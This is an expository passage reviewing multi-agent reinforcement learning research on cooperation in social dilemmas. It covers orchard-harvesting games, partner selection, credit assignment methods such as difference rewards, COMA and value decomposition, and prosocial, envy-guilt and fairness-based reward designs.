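Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained groups of such agents in an orchard much like Harvest's, where apples grow back only near other apples. These agents also had a beam, and one hit removed the target for 25 steps without directly rewarding or penalizing any agent. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could produce restraint when no other agent was taking the apples.

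Because individual returns say little about the state of a group, Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures. Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step, and peace is the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out. Sustainability, the average time step of a reward, is about 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps if the agents eat at a steady rate throughout, and about 250 if they eat steadily but finish everything by the halfway point. Equality, for N agents with returns Rᵢ, is

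E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

It falls to 1/N when one agent takes everything.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate what they found and gradually stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them nothing. Efficiency was close to its highest level in all of training. In the second, every agent became better at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. At the worst point, they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random, which left every agent worse off.

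The recovery began at around episode 1,500. With apples so scarce, agents discovered that removing a rival left more for them, and they kept using the beam even when apples were less scarce. Peace declined while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their original levels. The apples grew back because fighting kept enough agents out of the game, not because the agents had learned to hold back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. An experimenter who looked only at efficiency and sustainability could easily mistake the recovery for cooperation.

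In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire the beam, walls around parts of the orchard made it easier to keep others out, and inequality rose. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

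Perolat and colleagues also compared the returns of agents that used the beam with those of agents that did not. Late in training, an agent got a higher return by using the beam whatever the others did, so every agent had an incentive to use it. But the group collected the most when seven agents did not use it, so although conflict had saved the orchard, there was now more of it than was good for the group.

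*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Harvest and Cleanup in software that trains agents at least 50 times faster than an earlier standard set-up. It measures the apples left on the map as well as the agents' returns. The apple count shows depletion directly, but it would still not show whether apples remain because agents held back or because they were fighting. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), every team of language models tested on a variant of Harvest with hidden rules eventually exhausted the orchard, so depletion is not limited to small networks.

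### How choosing partners makes cooperation pay

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let agents choose whom to play with. In every round, each agent sees what all the others did in their last game and picks one of them, who cannot refuse. The pair then plays the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each a reward of 1. Each agent has one network that chooses partners and another that chooses whether to cooperate, and both learn only from that agent's own rewards.

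Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in any single game, whatever the partner does, but it also gives the agent a good record, which can attract partners. Each extra game of mutual cooperation is worth 3, so cooperating raises the agent's total payoff if it leads, on average, to more than a third of an extra game. Being picked by a defector doesn't reduce that total, because the lowest payoff is 0.

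A good record doesn't help an agent until others look for it when choosing partners. For about the first 2,500 episodes, agents chose partners badly and nearly all of them defected. They then learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. As a result, cooperators were chosen more often, and some of the agents that picked them cooperated too.

From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to copy their partner's last action, a strategy called tit-for-tat. A defector that picked one of these agents got a reward of 1 instead of 4. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 percent of the partners that agents chose had cooperated in their previous game. Cooperation was mostly stable after 15,000 episodes. With random pairing, agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

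Unconditional cooperators earned more than the agents that punished defectors. An agent punishes by defecting, which spoils its record and leaves it with fewer partners in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this loss and still benefited from the punishment. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that cooperation nevertheless depends on enough agents learning to punish.

The outcome also depends on how much the agents explore, or how often they try a random action. Agents that explored more moved through the stages faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little exploration, they did not reach the cooperative stage even in twice as many episodes.

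Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out further conditions mathematically. Their agents have no memory, only a probability of cooperating. Under one rule, a pair stays together if both cooperate, and otherwise the learner gets a new partner at random. Let b be what an agent gains from its partner's cooperation and c what it gains by defecting itself. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

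b × (variance of the probability of cooperating across the population) − 2c

Cooperating reduces an agent's reward by c in each round. In the first round, though, it also lets the agent keep a partner who has just cooperated and is therefore more likely than average to do so again. Keeping a particular partner helps only if agents differ in how likely they are to cooperate.

The benefit b must also be more than 8 times c, because the variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, although Russell and colleagues state only the looser bound of 4. The requirement weakens in longer episodes, which matters because b is only 3 times c in the payoffs that Anastassacos and colleagues used. Russell and colleagues also proved that such agents end up defecting if they always keep their partner or always change partners. Partner choice works by making cooperators meet cooperators, as relatedness does in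 Hamilton's rule, but it doesn't require any agent to be a copy of another.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) revisits the 2019 experiment, which Hailes and Musolesi also worked on. Son and colleagues trained 32 agents in 20 runs per setting, with payoffs under which an exploited agent loses 0.3 instead of nothing. Cooperation still emerged, so it can develop even when agents risk a loss by being picked as partners. When agents could see a possible partner's last five or ten actions, the population went through similar stages to those in the 2019 experiment. Cooperation spread more quickly when they could see only one action. Son and colleagues suggest that a longer record helps defectors tell unconditional cooperators from agents that will retaliate.

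Letting agents recognise one another reduced cooperation more. When agents saw a partner's identity and only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent of games. A defector only has to learn how to treat the one partner it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of the many defectors that pick it. When agents saw a partner's identity and five or ten of its past actions, mutual cooperation was above 50 percent.

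Son and colleagues also paired agents at random, but only with their neighbours in a network. When more than about a fifth of all possible pairs were neighbours, most randomly wired networks ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks often kept some cooperation. Agents with few neighbours meet the same ones repeatedly, so retaliation can change what a defector learns.

### When learning fails

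The effect of exploration on partner choice suggests that cooperation can fail even when the payoffs stay the same. Weng and Lee (2026) studied this directly in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent saw its own last action and those of its neighbours. All 900 agents shared one Q-network, which learned from all their experience.

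Weng and Lee describe full cooperation in this game as a stable equilibrium with the highest payoff. Repeated play makes this equilibrium possible if neighbours answer defection with defection. Yet at a fixed, intermediate level of temptation, cooperation was fairly high only when the agents explored little during training, and it fell steadily as they explored more. The pattern held across 30 runs per setting, on grids of up to 2,500 agents and with larger networks. It also held when the researchers switched off learning and had every agent take the action with the highest estimated value, so the defection came from what the network had learned and not from random moves during the test.

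Weng and Lee trace the problem to the shared network. When one agent defects at random, its neighbours observe a different situation, and all these experiences go into the same store of training data. Four cooperating neighbours might reflect lasting cooperation at one point in training and chance at another, but the network receives the same input both times and has to give it one value. As exploration increased, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were almost equal. Since every agent uses the same network, a drift towards defection affects all of them at once.

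Exploration also changes the incentives during training, since neighbours who act at random reward cooperation less reliably. But this cannot fully explain why cooperation fell as exploration increased. The fall disappeared when Weng and Lee gave the network both the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed, although the payoffs and the amount of random behaviour were the same as before. With this information, the network could distinguish periods of high and low exploration.

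There is weaker evidence that sharing parameters causes the failure. Weng and Lee state that the failure disappears when agents do not share a network, but their main comparison is with ten groups of 90 agents, and each group still shares one network. These groups coped better with strong exploration in one respect, since the level of temptation at which their cooperation broke down partly recovered. But they cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define a breakdown as cooperation below 15 percent for the groups and below 55 percent for the single network.

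Errors in learning can also produce cooperation. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) had five Q-learning agents play a public goods game in which a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.9 to every player, including the contributor. Keeping the money therefore always pays 0.1 more. With a high learning rate and little weight on future rewards, the agents contributed about 85 percent of the time, averaged over 100 runs. At the level of exploration used, an agent that had correctly learned the 0.1 difference would contribute only about 45 percent of the time. Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the other four do. If one of them switches its choice, the agent's payoff changes by 0.9, nine times the gain from defecting.

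## Experiments with one reward for the whole group

Even an agent that learns from its own reward can misjudge its choices when its partners also affect that reward. Mintz and Fu's agents did so when they kept contributing at a loss. If every agent learns from the group's total reward, each agent's reward includes the effects of all its partners' luck and mistakes.

A shared reward removes the conflict of interest between agents, because no agent can gain while another loses when all receive the same reward. The remaining difficulty is learning which actions increase the shared reward.

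### Noise from teammates

Suppose ten agents earn independent rewards, each with a variance of 1, and a certain action raises an agent's own reward by 0.5 on average. To detect this effect, the agent has to compare episodes with and without the action. With n episodes of each kind, the difference between the average rewards has a variance of 2/n, so the agent needs 32 of each for the effect to be twice the standard error.

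If the agent sees only the group's total, the effect is still 0.5, but the total has a variance of 10. The variance of the comparison is 20/n, so the agent needs 320 episodes of each kind, ten times as many. Using the group's average instead of its total does not help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor. If the agents' rewards rise and fall together, the variance of the total can be as high as 100.

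Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the corresponding formula for policy gradients. With N agents, the variance of one agent's gradient estimate is approximately

σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) × σ²(another agent's exploration)

To keep the error constant, the designer has to collect more data for each update as the team grows. Yang and Liu avoid this in systems such as cloud computing, where engineers already have a mathematical model of an efficient state. In their method, each agent learns whether its action moved the system towards that state, and up to 1,500 agents were trained within about ten episodes. Without such a model, the designer must get this information from the reward. Evolutionary algorithms that select whole teams by their total scores have a similar difficulty.

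### Lazy agents

The name "lazy agent" comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). In one of its experiments, a single learner controlled two agents and learned policies in which one agent worked and the other did almost nothing. Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interfered with the first and lowered the team reward, so training discouraged the second agent from trying.

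Suppose a two-player soccer team learns from the number of goals it scores, and the better player scores with 30 percent of its shots while the weaker one scores with 10 percent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of its teammate, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player learns to stop shooting, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

A lazy agent on a fully shared reward loses as much from its idleness as its teammates do, unlike a free-rider in a social dilemma, who gains by leaving the work to others. Changing the incentives would not help, because the lazy agent would already receive more reward by working.

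Sunehag and colleagues describe another problem with having each agent learn separately from the team reward. An agent that sees only the squares around it may receive points because a teammate delivered something on the other side of the map. Because it cannot see the cause, it may credit the points to its own actions at the time.

### Rewarding an agent for the difference it makes

One remedy is older than deep reinforcement learning. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed to reward agent i with

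Dᵢ = G(all agents' actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

where G is the team reward. They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. It is now usually called a difference reward.

In a simple example, two agents each choose one of two sites to search. One site is worth 8 points to the team and the other 3, and a second visitor to the same site adds nothing. Under the individual reward, agents at the same site split its points. The difference reward uses staying at home as the default action.

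| | Both at the 8-point site | One at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 8 | 11 |
| Individual reward | 4 each | 8 and 3 |
| Difference reward | 0 each | 8 and 3 |

When both agents are at the better site, an agent on individual reward loses 1 point by moving to the other site, so both stay and the team misses 3 points. If one agent moves, the team reward and that agent's difference reward both rise by 3. The two rewards always change by the same amount when an agent changes its action, because the subtracted term does not depend on that action. The subtraction also removes any points that the teammates would have earned without the agent. In the example with ten independent agents, it would bring the variance back down from 10 to 1.

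Wolpert and colleagues tested all three rewards on a bar problem in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go out. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest with six visitors and almost nothing when the bar is packed. Under individual reward, the visitors split the night's value equally. The agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 per night, and the group earned 3.25 per week. After 2,000 weeks, the group earned 6.01 per week with the team reward and 13.05 with the difference reward, close to the maximum. The team reward also led to the best outcome eventually, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward took.

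The group's total reward is highest when six nights have six visitors each and the other 132 agents attend the seventh. An agent on a quiet night then gets an individual reward of 0.37, while one on the crowded night gets almost nothing. An agent that moved from the crowded night to a quiet one would get about 0.31, but the group's total would fall slightly. The difference reward thus led most of the agents to accept very poor individual rewards, and anyone who cares about equality as well as the total might object to that.

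A designer can also compare an agent's action with the average of the actions it might have taken, instead of with a fixed default. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call this the "aristocrat utility". They used it to choose which of up to 1,000 faulty measuring devices to combine so that their errors cancelled out. Agents given the team reward struggled to learn even with 100 devices. With the aristocrat utility, agents outperformed a simple search algorithm, by up to a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

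The benefit of a less noisy signal depends on the size of the team. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that one such signal brought no improvement with three language-model agents, while another led to faster learning than shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons with nine agents. In *COSAC* (2026), Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues adapted the aristocrat utility to agents that act one after another. Their method fits a regression to the team rewards to estimate what each agent's action adds. In a simple test problem with 16 agents, its error in assigning credit was a thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the same credit.

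### Counterfactual baselines and value splitting

To compute a difference reward, the designer must know what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. This usually takes a simulator, and it is often unclear which default action to use. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the answer. The critic sees the full state and all the agents' actions, but only during training. For each agent, their method, COMA, computes

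Aᵢ = Q(state, all actions) − Σ π(a′) Q(state, the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a′)

where Q is the team return that the critic predicts and π(a′) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to each alternative action a′.

In the search example, suppose one agent is at the 8-point site and the other is equally likely to choose either site. The team gets 8 if the second agent joins the first and 11 if it goes to the other site, for an average of 9.5. So joining receives a credit of −1.5, and going to the other site receives +1.5. In small StarCraft battles, where each agent controlled one soldier and saw only its surroundings, COMA performed better on average than other methods that trained a policy and a critic together.

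Sunehag and colleagues instead split the predicted team return into one part per agent:

Q(all observations, all actions) ≈ Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + …

Here oᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. The learner receives only the team reward, not how much each agent contributed. It adjusts all the parts together until their sum predicts the team reward, and each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own part. The experiments used three kinds of two-player tasks. In Fetch, one of these, the team scored 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. After training, an agent's part of the value rose shortly before that agent made a delivery, although both agents received the points.

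Value splitting did much better than separate learners or a single central learner, but a lazy agent still appeared in Fetch when the map had a single narrow corridor. Sharing weights between the agents solved this, and they learned the task perfectly when they also received a label for their role. Agents that run on the same network and see the same thing will behave the same way, so it is harder for one to work while the other idles.

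A sum of the agents' separate values cannot represent every team reward. When the fund in the public goods game pays out only with three or more contributors, a contribution changes the group's total by −1 if it is the first or second, +5 if it is the third, and +1 after that. A sum gives the contribution the same value in every case. QMIX, a popular successor, combines the agents' values with a neural network, but the team value must never fall when one agent's value rises. It therefore cannot represent a choice that is good or bad depending on what the others do at the same moment.

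### Plain learning from the team reward

These methods were designed on the assumption that agents learn poorly from an undivided team reward. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. Every agent received the team reward, and the critic used only the individual agent's observations. On a standard set of StarCraft battles, this approach beat QMIX on three difficult maps. Without the limit on updates, the agents did badly on all six maps in that comparison, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. The researchers suggest that the limit keeps an agent from overreacting while its teammates are also changing.

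Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran a larger comparison, in which they tuned the methods and trained for up to 10 million steps. Independent PPO matched or beat QMIX on 21 of 23 maps, often by a small margin. These are some of the median win rates, in percent:

| Battle | PPO, critic sees one agent's view | PPO, critic sees global state | QMIX |
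|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units against 6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 6 against 8 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 10 against 11 | 93.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| 25 against 25 | 100 | 100 | 85.9 |
| 27 against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

Neither version of PPO splits the reward among the agents. A critic that sees the global state can still reduce the noise, because it predicts more of the team's return. This critic helped most in the largest battle in the table, but not in the one with 25 units a side. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, the local critic did slightly better with two players, averaging 24.0 against the global critic's 23.9. With five players, the local critic averaged 20.8, below both the global critic's 23.0 and the 21.3 of Sunehag and colleagues' value splitting.

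Details of the implementation can matter more than the choice of method. On a StarCraft map called "corridor", Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cited a win rate of 0 for PPO with a global critic, while Yu and colleagues reached 100 percent with the same method. Parameter sharing, which both teams used, probably helped the plain method as well. It trains one network on every agent's experience, which provides more data as the team grows, and it makes lazy agents less likely.

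The variance calculation is still correct, but collecting ten times as much data is practical in a fast simulator, and a good critic reduces the amount needed. StarCraft also has features that make the problem easier. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that its battles unfold over many steps, so agents can often respond to one another instead of making matching choices at the same time.

### Individual and shared rewards side by side

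In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, Li and Li (2024) compared individual and shared rewards for simulated drones that had to complete inspection tasks scattered over a grid and return to base before their batteries ran out. Each drone learned with its own Q-network. On a five-by-five grid with two to ten drones, the two rewards led to similar success rates, although drones with individual reward finished in fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid to eight by eight and increased the number of drones from 10 to 26. Success stayed near 100 percent with individual reward. With shared reward, it dropped sharply and missions took nearly the maximum number of steps.

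The result fits the variance calculation, but the larger grid also made tasks harder to reach, so team size may not explain the whole result. Li and Li had also chosen the exploration rate in tests of the individual reward.

The individual reward in the drone experiment is close to a difference reward. The simulator processes the drones' actions one at a time and rewards each drone for the progress its own action made towards the team's tasks. A drone also gets a bonus for remaining battery power, but only if the team finishes every task and all the drones can return safely. The experiment therefore supports giving agents precise credit for helping the team, but it does not test what happens when an agent's own interest conflicts with the team's.

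*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (Pais, 2026) examined whether a shared reward makes a network represent all the agents in much the same way. This might explain why, in earlier work with large populations of agents, team rewards produced uniform strategies where different roles would have been useful. Pais trained teams of five StarCraft units that all used the same network, with either a team-average reward or a reward proportional to the damage each unit did. The game randomly assigned each unit one of three types. Pais then trained a simple classifier to identify a unit's type from the network's internal activity.

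The classifier was right 75 percent of the time with shared reward and 73 percent with individual reward, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When Pais hid each unit's type, accuracy fell to 49 percent under both rewards. The network's representation therefore depended on what the agents could see and hardly at all on how the designer divided the reward.

Units with individual rewards varied more in their actions and won 48 percent of battles, while units with a shared reward won 39 percent. When unit types were hidden, the individually rewarded units won 39 percent and the shared-reward units 24 percent. Pais ran only three training runs per condition, and win rates in the first comparison varied so much between runs that the gap could be due to chance. The gap with hidden unit types is clearer. In a larger game with 48 agents, the individually rewarded team collected 74 percent of the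 return of a hand-written program and the shared-reward team 58 percent, but the two teams won the same share of games.

### Help that nobody sees

Credit is especially hard to assign when an agent cannot tell that another agent helped it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are opened within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the first agent must put down the key after using it. When the second agent finds the key, it cannot tell that the first agent ever held it.

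Malenfant and Richards tested many algorithms, including COMA, value splitting, QMIX and both versions of PPO. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Agents trained with COMA and the value-splitting methods also dropped the key less often than random agents and mostly stopped opening even their own doors. Early in training, an agent that drops the key too soon loses its own 0.5, and one that drops it at the right time still gains nothing unless its partner has learned to find and use the key. Agents can therefore learn to keep the key before they can discover the benefit of dropping it.

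Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Telling them their own last action helped, but only when they were trained with a plain policy gradient method. Those agents opened both doors far more often than chance. With this information and a memory, an agent could connect the later reward with having dropped the key. Agents trained with PPO still failed. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the cause is PPO's limit on updates, which was essential in StarCraft, but they did not establish this. The successful agents' results varied widely between runs, but became steadier when the researchers added a term to the gradient to account for how the shared part of the reward changes as the agents learn.

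### Coordination and cooperation at a cost

An agent loses nothing by leaving the key, because it doesn't need the key once its own door is open. The task tests coordination, where agents have the same interests and must find actions that work together. In a social dilemma, an agent also has to give up something it could have kept.

Du and colleagues explain the difference with football. Players who only want their team to win will pass whenever a pass is more likely to lead to a goal. If each player also gets a bonus for scoring, someone may shoot when a teammate is better placed. StarCraft battles and Hanabi have no such bonus. The drones earned their individual rewards by doing what the team needed, so their good results with individual reward are no reason to expect it to work in Cleanup, where an agent earns nothing for cleaning the river and the benefit goes mostly to others.

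The bar problem involves a sacrifice, and so does Checkers, another of Sunehag and colleagues' tasks. One player scores 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the other scores 1 and −1, and a wall of lemons stands in front of the apples. The team does best if the second player eats the lemons in the way and leaves the apples to its partner. If it learned only from its own points, it would be rewarded for doing the opposite. With the team reward, each lemon it eats takes 1 point from both players but helps clear the way to apples worth 10 to both, so eating lemons is no longer a sacrifice in terms of the reward it learns from. Agents that master Checkers have learned who should eat what, but it would take a separate test to show whether they would still eat lemons for an unfamiliar partner or when rewarded only for their own points.

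## Experiments with partly shared and prosocial rewards

A designer can choose a middle ground between individual and fully shared reward by making each agent's reward depend partly on how its partners do. Partial sharing adds less noise than full sharing. In the earlier example of ten agents with independent rewards, the team total has ten times the variance of one agent's own reward. If an agent instead gives its own reward a weight of 1 and each partner's reward a weight of 0.4, the variance is about 2.4 times as large as that of its own reward. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give the partners' rewards and in what form to include them.

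### A weight on the partner's reward

The plainest version for two players gives an agent

(1 − v) × own reward + v × partner's reward

where v = 0 is individual reward and v = 0.5 counts both players equally. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested it in games where cooperating is risky. Two players who hunt a stag together get 2 each. A player who forages gets 1 whatever its partner does, and a player who hunts alone suffers a loss. If that loss is 6, a selfish player gains by hunting only when it is at least 87.5 percent sure that its partner will hunt too. Untrained agents act almost at random, so they usually learn to forage.

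With v = 0.5, the same player needs to be only 44 percent sure that its partner will hunt, because it now bears half of its partner's loss if it forages while the partner hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising v in either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. Above a certain value of v, one prosocial player is enough to bring this about. It hunts even when it doubts its partner, the partner learns that hunting is the better choice, and both get higher rewards.

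In experiments with pairs, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In groups of five, the effect of one prosocial agent depended on who played whom. At the centre of a star-shaped network, it could bring the whole group to hunt, but it had little influence when everyone played everyone. In another game, each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and gave up some reward for it, and the lowest effort in the group determined the reward everyone received in return. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. If one player tries harder while another stays at the lowest effort, nobody benefits, so no weight on others' rewards can make the extra effort worthwhile.

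Exploration also affected the results. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, so an agent usually touched it while its partner was elsewhere. As a result, even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag, and the pair did much better only when both agents were prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a stag hunt, a lone prosocial agent may keep cooperating with a partner that exploits it.

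### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues tried a reward that depends on the gaps between agents. They took it from a model that economists use to explain why people turn down unfair offers and punish free-riders. Agent i learns from

rᵢ − e/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players. The weight e measures envy, the loss from being behind, and g measures guilt, the loss from being ahead. Because agents eat apples at different moments, the envy and guilt terms compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The best results came with e = 5 and g = 0.05.

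Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned the river consistently and the group collected a large total reward. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them, and it can reduce its guilt most quickly by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine free-riders, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

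In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, because the gaps between agents changed quickly with the positions of the apples and were a poor guide to who was overeating. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. With e = 5 in a group of five, an agent loses 1.25 for every point by which another agent is ahead, so it gains by giving up 1 point to take 50 from an agent with a clear lead. One envious agent can restrain all the others by punishing them. Guilt restrains only the agent that has it and makes that agent easy to exploit, so it works only if most of the group is guilty. With envy, the orchard survived and the agents ate more apples, but they lost much of the gain to punishment.

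When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt term in Cleanup or the envy term in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. Much of the effect therefore came from timing. In Harvest, an agent that picks every apple in a patch loses reward from the shortage much later, but an envious neighbour fines it immediately.

### Mixed social preferences

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how the group should divide its rewards. They measured the division as an angle:

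angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent's social value orientation, a term from psychology, is an angle representing how it prefers reward to be divided between itself and the others. An angle of 0° means everything goes to the agent, 45° means an equal division, and 90° means everything goes to the others. The agent learns from its own reward minus k × |preferred angle − actual angle|, where the actual angle represents how the reward was divided and k sets the weight of the preference.

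McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The games were Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate apple patches.

| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
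| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that all preferred an equal division earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Their preference is satisfied equally well whether everyone has one apple or a hundred, so it gives them no reason to produce more. Agents that all preferred to give everything away earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Some agents had to eat the apples for the group to earn any reward, so a few specialised in eating while the rest worked for them.

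McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn better policies. In Harvest, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But they did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the advantage may come from strong but incomplete altruism rather than from the mixture. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles helped slightly in Harvest when the average angle was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

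The agents also developed habits that were not part of the formula. In mixed populations, those with higher angles cleaned more, left the last apple in a patch more often and kept further away from other agents. They also set off for the river while they could still see apples. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that mixed orientations also produce different policies in games with other incentive structures.

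### Altruism with fairness

A group of complete altruists ends up unequal because each agent prefers giving everything away to sharing equally. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, changed the weighted sum to avoid this. For two agents, each learns from

((1 − v) × own^ρ + v × partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where own and partner's are total future rewards. At ρ = 1 this is the plain weighted sum, and a lower ρ penalises inequality more. With v = 0.7, three ways of dividing 20 points give these values:

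| Own reward, partner's reward | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | With fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 20 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 20, 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum is highest when the partner gets everything, but with fairness an equal division is best.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed. With v = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, and the pair earned 0.31 per time step. With a fully shared reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run and the pair earned 0.18. One agent also did all the cleaning in selfish pairs, which earned 0.12. Pairs with envy and guilt earned 0.14, and both agents cleaned in only two runs.

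They also varied the two preferences separately. More weight on the partner led to more cleaning, but at the highest weights the work and the rewards became very unequal. A lower ρ hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, the weight on the partner accounted for most of the effect, since rewards there were fairly equal anyway. The Harvest comparison with other methods used only one training run per method, so chance could explain the result. The comparisons in both games also don't show what would happen in larger groups.

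*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) similarly argues that altruism can conflict with the fairness that stable cooperation needs. It proposes an objective based on proportional fairness, a standard criterion that favours a high product of the agents' rewards rather than a high sum.

### How much sharing a game needs

Most of these researchers tried several weights and kept one that worked well. Willis and colleagues instead used their reward exchange to measure each game's self-interest level. This is the largest fraction s of its own reward that every agent can keep while all still prefer to cooperate.

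Willis and colleagues used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning. Each agent had its own network and learned with PPO. They first trained a single agent to play alone, then added players one at a time until the group was complete. Every agent kept all of its own reward, so this training produced skilled but selfish agents.

Next, they lowered s in nine steps, training the same networks for another 9,000 episodes at each step. They started with selfish agents because if even these become cooperative at some value of s, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable there. They ran the procedure five times and found the value of s with the highest average total reward. The self-interest level was the largest s whose average total reward was not statistically worse than this maximum.

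In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never recover once they are empty. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the patches alive, but with five or more the apples ran out. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the cost of slower regrowth, and its part shrinks as the group grows. Clean Up is a seven-player version of Cleanup. These are the average total rewards near the threshold:

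| Fraction kept (s) | Weight on each partner, relative to own reward | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

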